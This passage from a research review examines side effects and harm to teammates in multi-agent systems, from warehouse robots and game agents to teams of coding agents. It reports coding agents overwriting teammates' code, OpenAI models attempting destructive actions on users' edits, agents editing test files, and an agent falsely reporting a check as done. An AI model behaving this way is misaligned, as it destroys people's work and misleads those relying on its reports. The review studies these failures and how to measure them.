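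Choudhury and colleagues went further than RECON's designers in showing where a penalty might come from. In their method, a person approves or rejects combinations of actions, and a classifier learns to predict those judgments in other situations. When the program chose the combinations at random, the results in the box-pushing task were comparable to those with perfect knowledge of the harm. When it showed the person only the robots' usual routes, the results were less reliable because the classifier had seen too few examples of anything else. The experiments assumed that the person never makes mistakes, and the method assumes that harm is immediate and not catastrophic.

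### Later work: who should give way

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's later work has mostly moved away from blame. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) lists robots that hinder one another's tasks as a problem for future work. Handling them would remove one of the assumptions that keep RECON from applying to teammates. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026), robots first gather information together to find out which objective matters most where they are, such as protecting coral or saving energy, and then plan routes that don't collide, but the method doesn't divide blame.

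Other researchers have continued to work on measuring responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility based on how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently and on what each agent was capable of. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales penalties by each agent's responsibility score and derives the smallest penalty that keeps harm below a target.

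Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found that removing one agent at a time identifies the bottlenecks in a multi-agent system as well as methods that consider many combinations, and with much less computation. This is encouraging for difference rewards, but a bottleneck is by definition an agent the others can't replace. In the corridor with three robots, any two are enough to cause the harm, so it still happens when one is removed, and the test doesn't show which robots contributed. In a medical system, Lu and colleagues also found that an agent's contribution to accurate diagnosis often had little to do with its contribution to ethical behaviour, so an agent's usefulness to the task is a poor guide to its share of the blame.

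*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest successor to RECON in aim. It starts with two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Either could give way, so a method based on who could have prevented the collision gives no reason to blame one more than the other. But the robot with the package loses more by waiting. The paper's method, LiRA, therefore divides the penalty in whatever way leads to the highest total reward.

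A designer sets a limit on some shared cost, such as collisions. A multiplier *λ* rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Each agent then learns from this reward:

own reward − *N* × *λ* × *ρ*<sub>i</sub> × shared cost

*N* is the number of agents and *ρ*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s share, and the shares add up to 1. With two robots, a cost of 3 and *λ* at 2, each robot loses 6 points if the shares are equal. If the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, one robot loses 9 points and the other loses 3. To choose the shares, LiRA pauses training, runs several short trial continuations, estimates how changing the shares would affect total reward, and adjusts the shares accordingly. It then discards the trials and resumes training.

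The table shows total reward in four simulations, with standard deviations. In the third column, each agent has its own multiplier, which adjusts separately.

| Task | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use in 3 buildings (thousands) | −16.9 ± 3.0 | −16.9 ± 3.0 | −14.5 ± 1.7 |
| Stock control with 400 agents (millions) | −596.3 ± 5.0 | −597.3 ± 3.8 | −591.4 ± 4.5 |
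| Harvesting with 7 agents | 42.7 ± 12.2 | 44.7 ± 3.8 | 50.3 ± 2.5 |
| Driving with 4 cars | 49.7 ± 22.2 | 60.9 ± 13.5 | 64.3 ± 20.0 |

Learned shares did best in every task, though with only three to six training runs each, several of the gaps are small compared with the variation. The cars also had fewer safety incidents with learned shares, at 0.89 per thousand steps against 1.02 with equal shares and 1.34 with separate multipliers. In the energy task, the separate multipliers started equal and were all adjusted using the same total cost, so they stayed equal and gave no information about individual agents.

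Cao and colleagues examined one run of the energy task in detail. Two of the three buildings were too cold, and LiRA assigned them 39.5% and 38.7% of the penalty for excess electricity use. They then cooled less, which saved electricity and made both more comfortable. Neither building sacrificed anything, since each would have earned more by cooling less even without a penalty. At least in this run, their larger shares of the penalty corrected a mistake in what the buildings had learned and had little to do with dividing a sacrifice.

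The result is also sensitive to LiRA's settings. Three of the six variations that Cao and colleagues tried in the energy task led to lower total reward than equal shares. The shares are also the same in every situation, so the robot with the larger share would still have the stronger incentive to give way when it was the one carrying the urgent package.

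## Teams of coding agents: damage to a teammate's work

The warehouse robots received a numerical penalty once someone had identified the harm. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, usually works from written instructions. These describe its own task and may not mention that another agent is changing the same code, an omission like the one in the vase example. The agent can then follow its instructions perfectly and still delete lines the other has just written, or change a function the other relies on.

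The damage is often easier to repair than a death in a game. Version control systems such as Git store earlier versions of the code, so anyone who notices a deletion can usually undo it. Agents can also tell each other what they plan to do, but in studies from 2026, neither version control nor communication reliably protected teammates' work.

### Success alone and in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the best-known benchmark of this kind, measures only whether the final program works. It has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to separate copies of the same code and can message each other. A program then merges the copies and runs the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent adding both features.

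On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. But if each feature had succeeded independently at the per-feature rate implied by the two-agent result, three agents would have reached about 57% and four about 47%. The rest of the drop probably comes from how the agents affected one another.

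Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, also tracked what happened to each agent's lines. They wrote 155 pairs of tasks, as if two developers had made separate requests that happened to involve the same code. In one pair, both agents change a function that checks whether a variable name is valid. One agent has to make it reject accented letters and reserved words, and the other has to add an option that accepts names containing dots. One function can do both, but the obvious solutions change the same lines. The tasks conflict like this in 85 of the pairs, and in the other 70 the two agents build parts that have to fit together.

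The table shows how often both tasks succeeded. The open-weight column averages six set-ups, which pair each of three models with each of two programs for running coding agents.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.8, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.8, fitting together | Open-weight, conflicting | Open-weight, fitting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
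| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

The bottom row mostly reflects failures to coordinate, not damage. Agents working at the same time had separate copies of the code, so neither could delete the other's lines, much as SMAC's agents couldn't shoot a teammate. When agents worked at the same time on conflicting tasks, 58% of Claude's failures were cases where each agent's code passed its own tests but none of three automatic methods could merge the two versions. Both versions still existed, so a developer could have combined them by hand.

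### Overwritten lines

When the agents took turns in one workspace, the second could destroy the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. Their analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.8 and found overwrites in 23% of hand-offs on conflicting tasks and 5% on tasks that had to fit together. The first agent's task passed its tests in 37% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one. The second agent's pass rate was about the same in both cases.

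These figures may exaggerate the effect of overwriting, because agents may overwrite more often when two tasks are especially hard to reconcile. A count of deleted lines can also include harmless rewriting. A better test compares the first agent's result with what it achieves when nobody changes its code afterwards, as SafeLife compares a board with an untouched copy. The study's pass rates for the separate tasks make this comparison possible. In each conflicting pair, task A comes from an existing benchmark and the researchers added task B.

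| Conflicting tasks | Agent left alone | One agent with both tasks | First agent, after the second has edited the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 78% | 74% |
| Task B, Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 76% | 66% |
| Task A, open-weight average | 77% | 73% | 70% |
| Task B, open-weight average | 86% | 75% | 55% |

Task B's pass rate fell the most, dropping by 26 percentage points with Claude when another agent worked on the code afterwards. A single agent that knew about both tasks also did 16 points worse on B, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the difficulty of combining the two. The remaining 10 points are a rough estimate of the damage done by an agent that didn't know what its predecessor had been trying to do. For the open-weight models, the same calculation gives about 20 points. The figures come from separate runs, and Claude attempted only 50 conflicting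 pairs, so small differences mean little.

Task A may have been harmed less because the two tasks involve different kinds of change. In the variable-name example, the agent with task A replaces most of the function, which can easily remove the new option for dots, while the agent with task B only has to add to whatever code it finds.

Giving agents access to the edit history, which showed who had made each earlier change, raised overwrites from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to make agents more careful. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a teammate's edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same lines as existing code and built on them. This is an unusual kind of harm from ignorance, because the agent could see the lines but misunderstood their purpose.

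The history also made deleted work easier to restore, which led agents to undo some of each other's changes. When each agent had two turns, the share of runs in which one agent deleted the other's lines and the other restored them rose from 15% to 39%. Extra turns cost considerably more but didn't raise the success rate.

### Changes that merge cleanly and still break something

An agent can also damage a teammate's work without editing any of the teammate's code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a temporary store of recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once in the database without clearing the cache. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the service can still quote a price of 100 after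 the price has fallen to 80.

Xia and colleagues counted tests that passed with each change alone but failed with both together. They first had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Only one of 834 runs contained such a failure. They then constructed tasks in which one change altered a Django function that the other agent had to use, and 105 of 108 runs failed.

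Neither result estimates how often this happens in everyday work. Human reviewers had already approved the real changes, and the researchers kept only pairs that merged without a conflict. The constructed tasks contained a breaking change by design.

The first count showed far more damage, partly because the researchers had tested each change alone only on its own task, but the combination on both tasks. If one agent's change failed the other task's tests by itself, the failure looked like a result of combining the changes. Some agents had also edited the test files. Almost all the apparent damage disappeared once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time.

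### Unrequested changes by a single agent

Agents that work alone also make unnecessary changes. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful solutions from 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see if the solution still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of an agent's blocks of changes were unnecessary, compared with about 14% for human developers. Under a stricter check that also considered how the program behaved, the agents' share was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'.

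Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error in a situation the tests didn't cover. Some unneeded changes may be harmless or even improvements, but they could also cause problems for another agent that relied on the old behaviour. The study had no second agent, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

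Clearer instructions may prevent some of these changes. In a pilot with 40 maintenance tasks, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) compared agents with and without explicit information about the role of each file or other item. The information reduced unnecessary edits from 56 to 22 and missing edits from 62 to 34, and increased the number of tasks in which agents passed the required tests from 11 to 26. The simulated aircraft in the friendly-fire study became less effective when their designers tried to make them safer, but these agents became both safer and more effective, probably because they could use the same information to decide what to change and what to leave alone.

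OpenAI has tried a remedy closer to the rewards in games. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while they were working. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models, where 1 is the best possible:

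| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Preserving the user's work during a clean-up | Undoing exactly its own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test, which resembles its training, but did worse than its predecessor on the other two, which require the agent to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. The model had learned to leave a user's edits alone in one situation, but evidently not in general. SafeLife's designers kept their damage score out of training for this reason. OpenAI later trained agents on clean-ups as well, and GPT-5.5 scored much higher, though it still often lost the user's work in these deliberately difficult cases. These tests measure damage to a person's work,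 but OpenAI points out that other agents may be changing the same workspace. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data.

### Separate workspaces, file ownership and messages

The simplest way to stop agents from overwriting each other's work is to give them separate workspaces. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends Git worktrees, which give each agent its own folder and line of development while all of them share one stored history. Agents then don't see each other's unfinished edits.

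*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compares two arrangements, worktrees and file ownership alone. In both, a manager agent divided a large project among several others. With file ownership alone, the agents shared one folder and were told to keep to different files. The table shows the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Project | One agent | Shared folder, assigned files | Separate worktrees |
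|---|---|---|---|
| Building Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

Assigning files helped a little when the project already had a clear file structure. When the manager had to work out a structure from a research paper, the team did slightly worse than one agent. Worktrees gave the best results on both kinds of project, but cost about four times as much as a single agent for the libraries and twice as much for the papers. The scores measure the quality of the finished work, not how many files the agents in the shared folder overwrote.

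Worktrees postpone the conflict between two changes until someone merges them. The agents in *CooperBench* had separate workspaces and still failed most of the time. Geng and Neubig gave their agents two further advantages. The manager handed out tasks only when the code they depended on was ready, and any agent whose work caused a merge conflict had to fix it, which settled who was responsible without calculating blame.

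Khatua and colleagues found that messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. Agents that opened with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but often failed to agree on what the code should do. Of 50 failures that the researchers examined by hand, 42% occurred because an agent received its partner's plan but acted as if the partner weren't following it.

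The best messaging system that Mediratta and colleagues tested doubled Claude's success rate on conflicting tasks, from 16% to 32%, at nearly twice the cost. Agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but they read only 21% to 23% of messages before their first edit and left about a third unread.

The success rate rose to 56% when each agent also received the other's instructions. In 85% of these conversations about conflicting tasks, the agents chose one of them to own the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Runs succeeded 61% of the time when the agents chose an owner and 29% of the time when they didn't. But in 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew, so the code was protected but the agents no longer worked as a team.

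## The cases compared: teammate harm as a measure of side effects, and the three remedies

The cases so far differ in who gets hurt, whether the harm makes the agent's own task harder, and whether anyone counted it.

| Case | Who or what is harmed | Does the reward count it? | Does it hurt the agent's task? | Can it be undone? | Did anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (SMAC) | Teammate lost to the enemy | Not by default | Usually | Injuries sometimes, deaths no | No, only wins |
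| Pommerman | Teammate caught in a blast | Only in some entries, such as Skynet | Usually | No | No published count |
| Air combat | Teammate shot down | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, under two of three rewards |
| Survival game | Teammate left outside the safe zone | Not the first death | Only indirectly | No | Partly |
| Dota 2 | Hero killed or abandoned | Yes | Usually | Yes, heroes return after a delay | No, only skill ratings |
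| SafeLife | Green cells | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, with a hidden score |
| Craft-World | Another agent that needs the key | Only with a caring coefficient | No | Yes, until the first agent leaves | Yes, as the other agent's reward |
| Assistant on a grid | Bystander boxed in | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Warehouse robots | People kept out of a corridor | Only after a monitor adds a penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
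| Coding agents | Teammate's code | Instructions often leave it out | Not the agent's own part | Usually | In some studies |

In StarCraft, Pommerman, air combat and Dota 2, losing a teammate usually makes it harder to win. Among these cases, only the air-combat researchers published a count of friendly kills, and their reward already penalised those kills. In SafeLife, Craft-World, the assistant's grid and the warehouse, the harm does not affect the agent's own task, and researchers measured it in all four. No case in the table combines a direct attack on a teammate, a reward that does not account for the attack and a published count.

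### What speaks for counting harm to teammates

Hits on teammates are easy to count. A simulator can log each one along with the agent that caused it, whereas SafeLife's damage score requires an untouched copy of the board.

The harm also comes from doing the task well. In the opening one-shot example, firing wins 78.2% of games and holding fire wins 50%, but firing also hits the teammate 30% of the time. The robot likewise breaks the vase because the vase is in its way. A benchmark that put fragile objects where the agent had no reason to go would mostly measure clumsiness.

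A teammate is also an identifiable victim, and if it has its own reward, a researcher can measure its loss. In Craft-World, for example, the other agent loses 90 points when the first one keeps the key. SafeLife has no such victim, so its score measures change more than harm. If side effects matter mainly because they harm others, as Amodei and colleagues thought, then measuring a victim's loss is closer to the real concern.

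Penalties have also failed in a similar way in both kinds of environment, making simulated aircraft and SafeLife agents too cautious. Researchers can therefore learn something from friendly fire about how penalties fail, even if the number of hits measures nothing outside the game.

### Why a low count can mislead

Even a win-only reward gives a useful teammate some protection, which a vase or a bystander lacks.

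Because of this difference, the two kinds of restraint can even conflict. Suppose the agent has two weapons that hit the enemy equally often. The first has a 30% chance of hitting the teammate. The second never hits the teammate but always hits a bystander. The team wins 78.2% of games with the first weapon and 86% with the second. An agent that learned to maximise wins would choose the second weapon, so it would hit the bystander every time and its friendly-fire count would be zero.

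The protection also varies with team size. Selmonaj and colleagues trained aircraft in pairs, then tested them in fights of up to five against five, where they won slightly more often. They suggested this may be because losing one of two aircraft leaves the survivor facing two opponents alone, which is riskier than losing one of five. If so, an agent in a large team has less reason to spare any one teammate, and friendly-fire rates from teams of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

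Side effects that stop an agent from completing its task are also relatively easy to identify, according to Saisubramanian and colleagues, while those that leave the task unaffected are hard to identify at the design stage. They collect real incidents in a public repository, and their examples include two robot vacuum cleaners that affected people who were not helping them clean. One in Florida ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, a problem that, according to their survey, emerged only after the product reached Asia.

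Designers of team games, by contrast, expect friendly fire and often account for it in the reward. In *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026), one team's reward encourages robots to aim at enemies while avoiding obstacles and accidental attacks on allies. The opposing team's reward covers distance, aim, obstacles and boundaries, but has no term for allies. A low friendly-fire count on the first team would show only that the robots had learned to do what their reward encouraged.

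These objections weaken a low count as evidence more than a high one. If an agent often shoots useful teammates even though its reward gives it some reason not to, it will probably be no more careful with things that are useless to it. A low count could result from general restraint, but it could equally result from the teammates' usefulness, a penalty or a lack of shots.

### Whether restraint carries over to other things

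No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents trained to spare their teammates also spare bystanders or objects, so the claim that friendly fire is a proxy for side effects in general is a guess.

Amodei and colleagues had already hoped that restraint learned on one task might carry over to others. They suggested training agents on many tasks and storing what the agents learned about side effects separately from what they learned about the tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

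Miret and colleagues came closest to testing this in SafeLife, where a safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks. But the safe agent had learned from a signal about damage to cells, and the test also measured damage to cells, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that learns to avoid harming one kind of thing will also avoid harming another.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) proposes that an agent estimate how its actions affect someone else by imagining itself in their position. A robot that has learned that falls damage it could then apply the lesson to other robots, people and animals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that the method assumes the other party gets at least some of the same rewards. That assumption might hold for a teammate or a bystander, but it's hard to see how it would hold for a vase.

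The experiment most directly relevant to this gap, from *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, puts a person and breakable objects in the same room. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) based it on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Vats stand in its way, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one. Neither breaking a vat nor rescuing the person affects the task reward.

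The researchers added two terms to this reward. One penalises actions that reduce what the agent itself could achieve on a set of random goals. The other, a care term, estimates how the agent's action changes what someone in the other person's position could achieve on the same goals. The table shows results from the end of training.

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With care term | With both |
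|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trapped, vat on the route: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person trapped away from the route: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Agents with only the care term reliably rescued people, but they also smashed nearly every vat when nobody was there. Agents with only the side-effect penalty left the vats intact, even when that meant not rescuing the people inside. On its face, this is evidence against carry-over, since concern for people did not lead agents to avoid damaging objects.

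The 0.7% result is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows almost directly from the formula. The care term measures changes in someone's prospects, so it has nothing to measure in an empty room. The agents also trained and were scored in the same layout, so nobody tested whether a habit learned around people would persist without them. In a layout with a trapped person and some other vats, agents with only the care term left 56% of those vats intact, about as many as agents with both terms. Tong and colleagues suggest that leaving vats alone may also serve other people's interests, in which case the vats were protected only because someone was there.

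The experiment also shows that counting good outcomes can be misleading. When the trapped person's vat stood on the shortest route, agents with only the task reward rescued the person 98.7% of the time because they were taking a shortcut. The same kind of agent rescued nobody when the vat stood to one side.

The evidence from coding agents is also discouraging. GPT-5.3-Codex learned to leave a user's edits alone, but this did not carry over to clean-ups, where the same user could lose the same kind of property.

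### The remedies applied to the one-shot example

The example shows how much each remedy can change a single decision. A win here scores 1 and a loss 0, so the expected score equals the chance of winning. With the earlier scoring of +1 and −1, the difference rewards and penalties below would be twice as large.

If holding fire is the default action, the difference reward is 0.782 − 0.5 = +0.282 for firing and 0 for holding fire. The agent still fires, because a difference reward can't change which action is best.

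A penalty for each hit on the teammate changes the decision only if it exceeds 0.94, since 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282. The designer would have to treat a hit on a teammate as almost as bad as a lost game. Even a larger penalty doesn't rule out all risky shots. If *q* is the probability of hitting the teammate, the agent holds fire only when the penalty exceeds 0.36/*q* − 0.26. With a penalty of 1, the agent still shoots when the risk of hitting the teammate is as high as about 29%, and with a penalty of 5, about 7%.

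Impact penalties in the stricter sense don't single out teammates. Suppose the agent loses the same amount for every unit it hits, friend or enemy. Its shot hits 1.1 units on average, so a penalty above about 0.26 per unit deters it. But a penalty above 0.45 also deters shots that endanger only the enemy, because those shots raise the chance of winning by 0.36 and hit the enemy 80% of the time. The designer needs a value between 0.26 and 0.45, but in a real game this range would be unknown and would vary from shot to shot. SafeLife avoids part of this problem by exempting the cells the agent is supposed to change.

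Reward sharing has no effect in the original example because the agents already share the whole reward. It matters only if they have individual rewards. Suppose the shooter earns 1 for hitting the enemy and the teammate loses some reward when it is hit. Firing earns the shooter 0.8 on average, so the shooter holds fire only if its share of the teammate's loss exceeds 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. With the half share that Selmonaj and colleagues used, the teammate would have to lose more than 5.33 per hit. If the teammate lost only 2, even full sharing would not stop the shooter from firing.

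All these results assume a good shot. The next table adds a poor shot, which hits the enemy only 10% of the time, and replaces the teammate with a bystander whose injury doesn't affect the battle. The risk to whoever is in the way stays at 30%.

| Chance of hitting the enemy | In the line of fire | Chance of winning by firing | Difference reward | Penalty per hit needed to stop the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
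| 80% | Teammate | 78.2% | +0.282 | 0.94 |
| 80% | Bystander | 86% | +0.36 | 1.20 |
| 10% | Teammate | 45.65% | −0.0435 | None |
| 10% | Bystander | 54.5% | +0.045 | 0.15 |

When a poor shot endangers a teammate, the difference reward favours holding fire even without an extra penalty. The plain win-or-lose reward does too, but an agent learning from it would need to try firing and holding fire about 1,050 times each before the gap in win rate reached two standard errors. If a simulator could replay each game with the agent holding fire and all other chance events unchanged, about 250 shots would be enough.

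An agent that earns 1 per enemy hit would keep taking the poor shot, because the shot earns it 0.1 on average. Sharing the teammate's loss would stop the agent once its share exceeded 0.33, a much lower threshold than for the good shot.

Better credit assignment does not protect bystanders. A poor shot past a bystander slightly raises the chance of winning, so an agent with a perfect difference reward takes it. Suppose an agent fires at every opportunity, and half of these are good shots and half poor. After learning from an accurate difference reward, it will hit teammates on 15% of opportunities instead of 30%, but it will still hit bystanders on 30%. A researcher who counted only teammates would conclude that the agent had halved its side effects.

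### Which causes the remedies address

Harm to teammates can come from misplaced blame, omission, ignorance or sacrifice. **Credit assignment** corrects misplaced blame. It helps an agent recognise reckless shots that were already bad choices under the reward, which in the example are those with less than about a 19% chance of hitting the enemy. It can't account for harm that the reward leaves out, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method likewise needs someone else to identify the harm first.

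An **impact penalty** addresses omission if its measure of impact includes the harm. A penalty based on the options the agent itself loses may miss harm to a teammate or bystander it doesn't need. A penalty for a named harm is more reliable but covers only that harm. Either kind can also reduce sacrifice by lowering its net reward, but the agent will then give up some useful shots along with the harmful ones.

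**Reward sharing** also addresses omission, but only when the victim has its own reward and that reward includes the loss. The shared reward in the air-combat study didn't meet this condition. Sharing can also make misplaced blame worse, because each agent's reward then depends on more things it didn't do.

None of the three remedies gives an agent information it lacks when it acts. An agent that can't see its teammate needs better observations, and one that doesn't know what its weapon does needs safe practice. Coding agents can also lack information they need. When Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, they attributed 32% to agents that didn't keep their commitments and 26% to breakdowns in communication. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the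 report and couldn't see the first agent's workspace. To make such promises checkable, Khatua and colleagues recommend steps such as pasting a function's exact definition into a message and testing the combined code before declaring it safe.

They also suggest a reason agents ignore accurate messages. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But teammates working in separate copies of the code need to trust such claims from each other. If this hypothesis is correct, a larger penalty for damaged work would do little good.

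Sacrificing a teammate needs no remedy if the teammate matters only as a means of winning. Otherwise, the designer has to decide how large the penalty for hitting a teammate should be. In the one-shot example, setting it below 0.94 means accepting the 30% risk.

### A better test

A more informative test would turn friendly fire on and keep harm to teammates as a hidden score. The simulator would log every hit and its cause. The agents would have no hand-written safety filters, because these can lower the count without the agent learning anything. The rule Gao and colleagues wrote against bombing near a teammate, for example, can do this.

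SMAC's code is a possible starting point if someone adds a weapon that can hit allies, such as the siege tank, but its reward settings need care. Gupta and colleagues explain that turning `reward_only_positive` off and setting `reward_negative_scale` to 0 removes allied losses from the reward, but isn't equivalent to leaving `reward_only_positive` on. When that setting is on, the code takes the absolute value of the change in the enemies' health, so agents may earn reward when an enemy recovers. On some maps, agents performed better with it off.

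The teammates' survival should not affect who wins. A designer could log each hit and visibly mark the teammate, but let the teammate continue at full strength. Alternatively, teammates could cross the battlefield after finishing their part of the task. In the one-shot example, the chance of winning would then be 95% if the shot hits the enemy and 50% if it misses, whatever happens to the teammate. The designer can check that hits on teammates don't affect the outcome by making them occur at random and comparing win rates. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take about 5,000 games with hits and 5,000 without.

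Some battles should still include teammates who affect the result. If agents hit those teammates less often than the others, the difference shows how much of the agents' apparent restraint depends on the teammates' usefulness.

Agents also need a way to do the task without causing harm, with a known reduction in their chance of winning. Suppose that, in addition to the 80% weapon that endangers the teammate, the agent has a weapon that never hits teammates but hits the enemy only 70% of the time. Choosing the safe weapon lowers the chance of winning by 4.5 percentage points and prevents an average of 0.3 hits on the teammate, so the agent gives up 0.15 wins for each hit it avoids. An agent that maximises wins would never choose it. By varying the safe weapon's accuracy, a researcher could find the most wins an agent will give up to avoid one hit on a teammate, in the same units as the penalties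 above.

The results should list the number of shots, hits per shot with a teammate in range, and the win rate separately. Leike and colleagues combine success and safety in a single hidden score, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. That is reasonable for ranking agents, but a combined score would make it hard to tell whether a team had learned to choose its shots or had stopped fighting, which was unclear from the air-combat results.

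A test with bystanders and breakable objects would provide the missing transfer check. One group of agents would be rewarded only for winning, and another would also lose reward for hitting teammates. Researchers would then put bystanders and objects in the line of fire and compare how often each group hit them. These hits would still be a hidden score for the second group, since its training penalized only hits on teammates.

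If agents never see these bystanders in training, they may react to them oddly just because they are new. If bystanders appear within range and hits on them have no effect on reward, the agents learn that such hits are not penalized. A compromise is to show bystanders during training only where no weapon can reach them, such as behind a wall. Some test battles should contain objects but no people, since the agents in the vat experiment behaved quite differently in empty rooms.

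The test would need several maps and several kinds of victim. Leike and colleagues warn that each of their hidden scores fits one environment and may not apply to other cases of the same problem. They also left multi-agent problems out of their collection because these were harder to build as small grid worlds.

If the agents penalised for hitting teammates also hit fewer bystanders and objects than the win-only agents, while firing as often and winning about as much, that would be some evidence that friendly fire can serve as a measure of side effects. If only their hits on teammates fell, they would have learned only to avoid hitting teammates. A third group, trained with an impact penalty that doesn't specify who or what is harmed, would show whether a general remedy protects bystanders any better.
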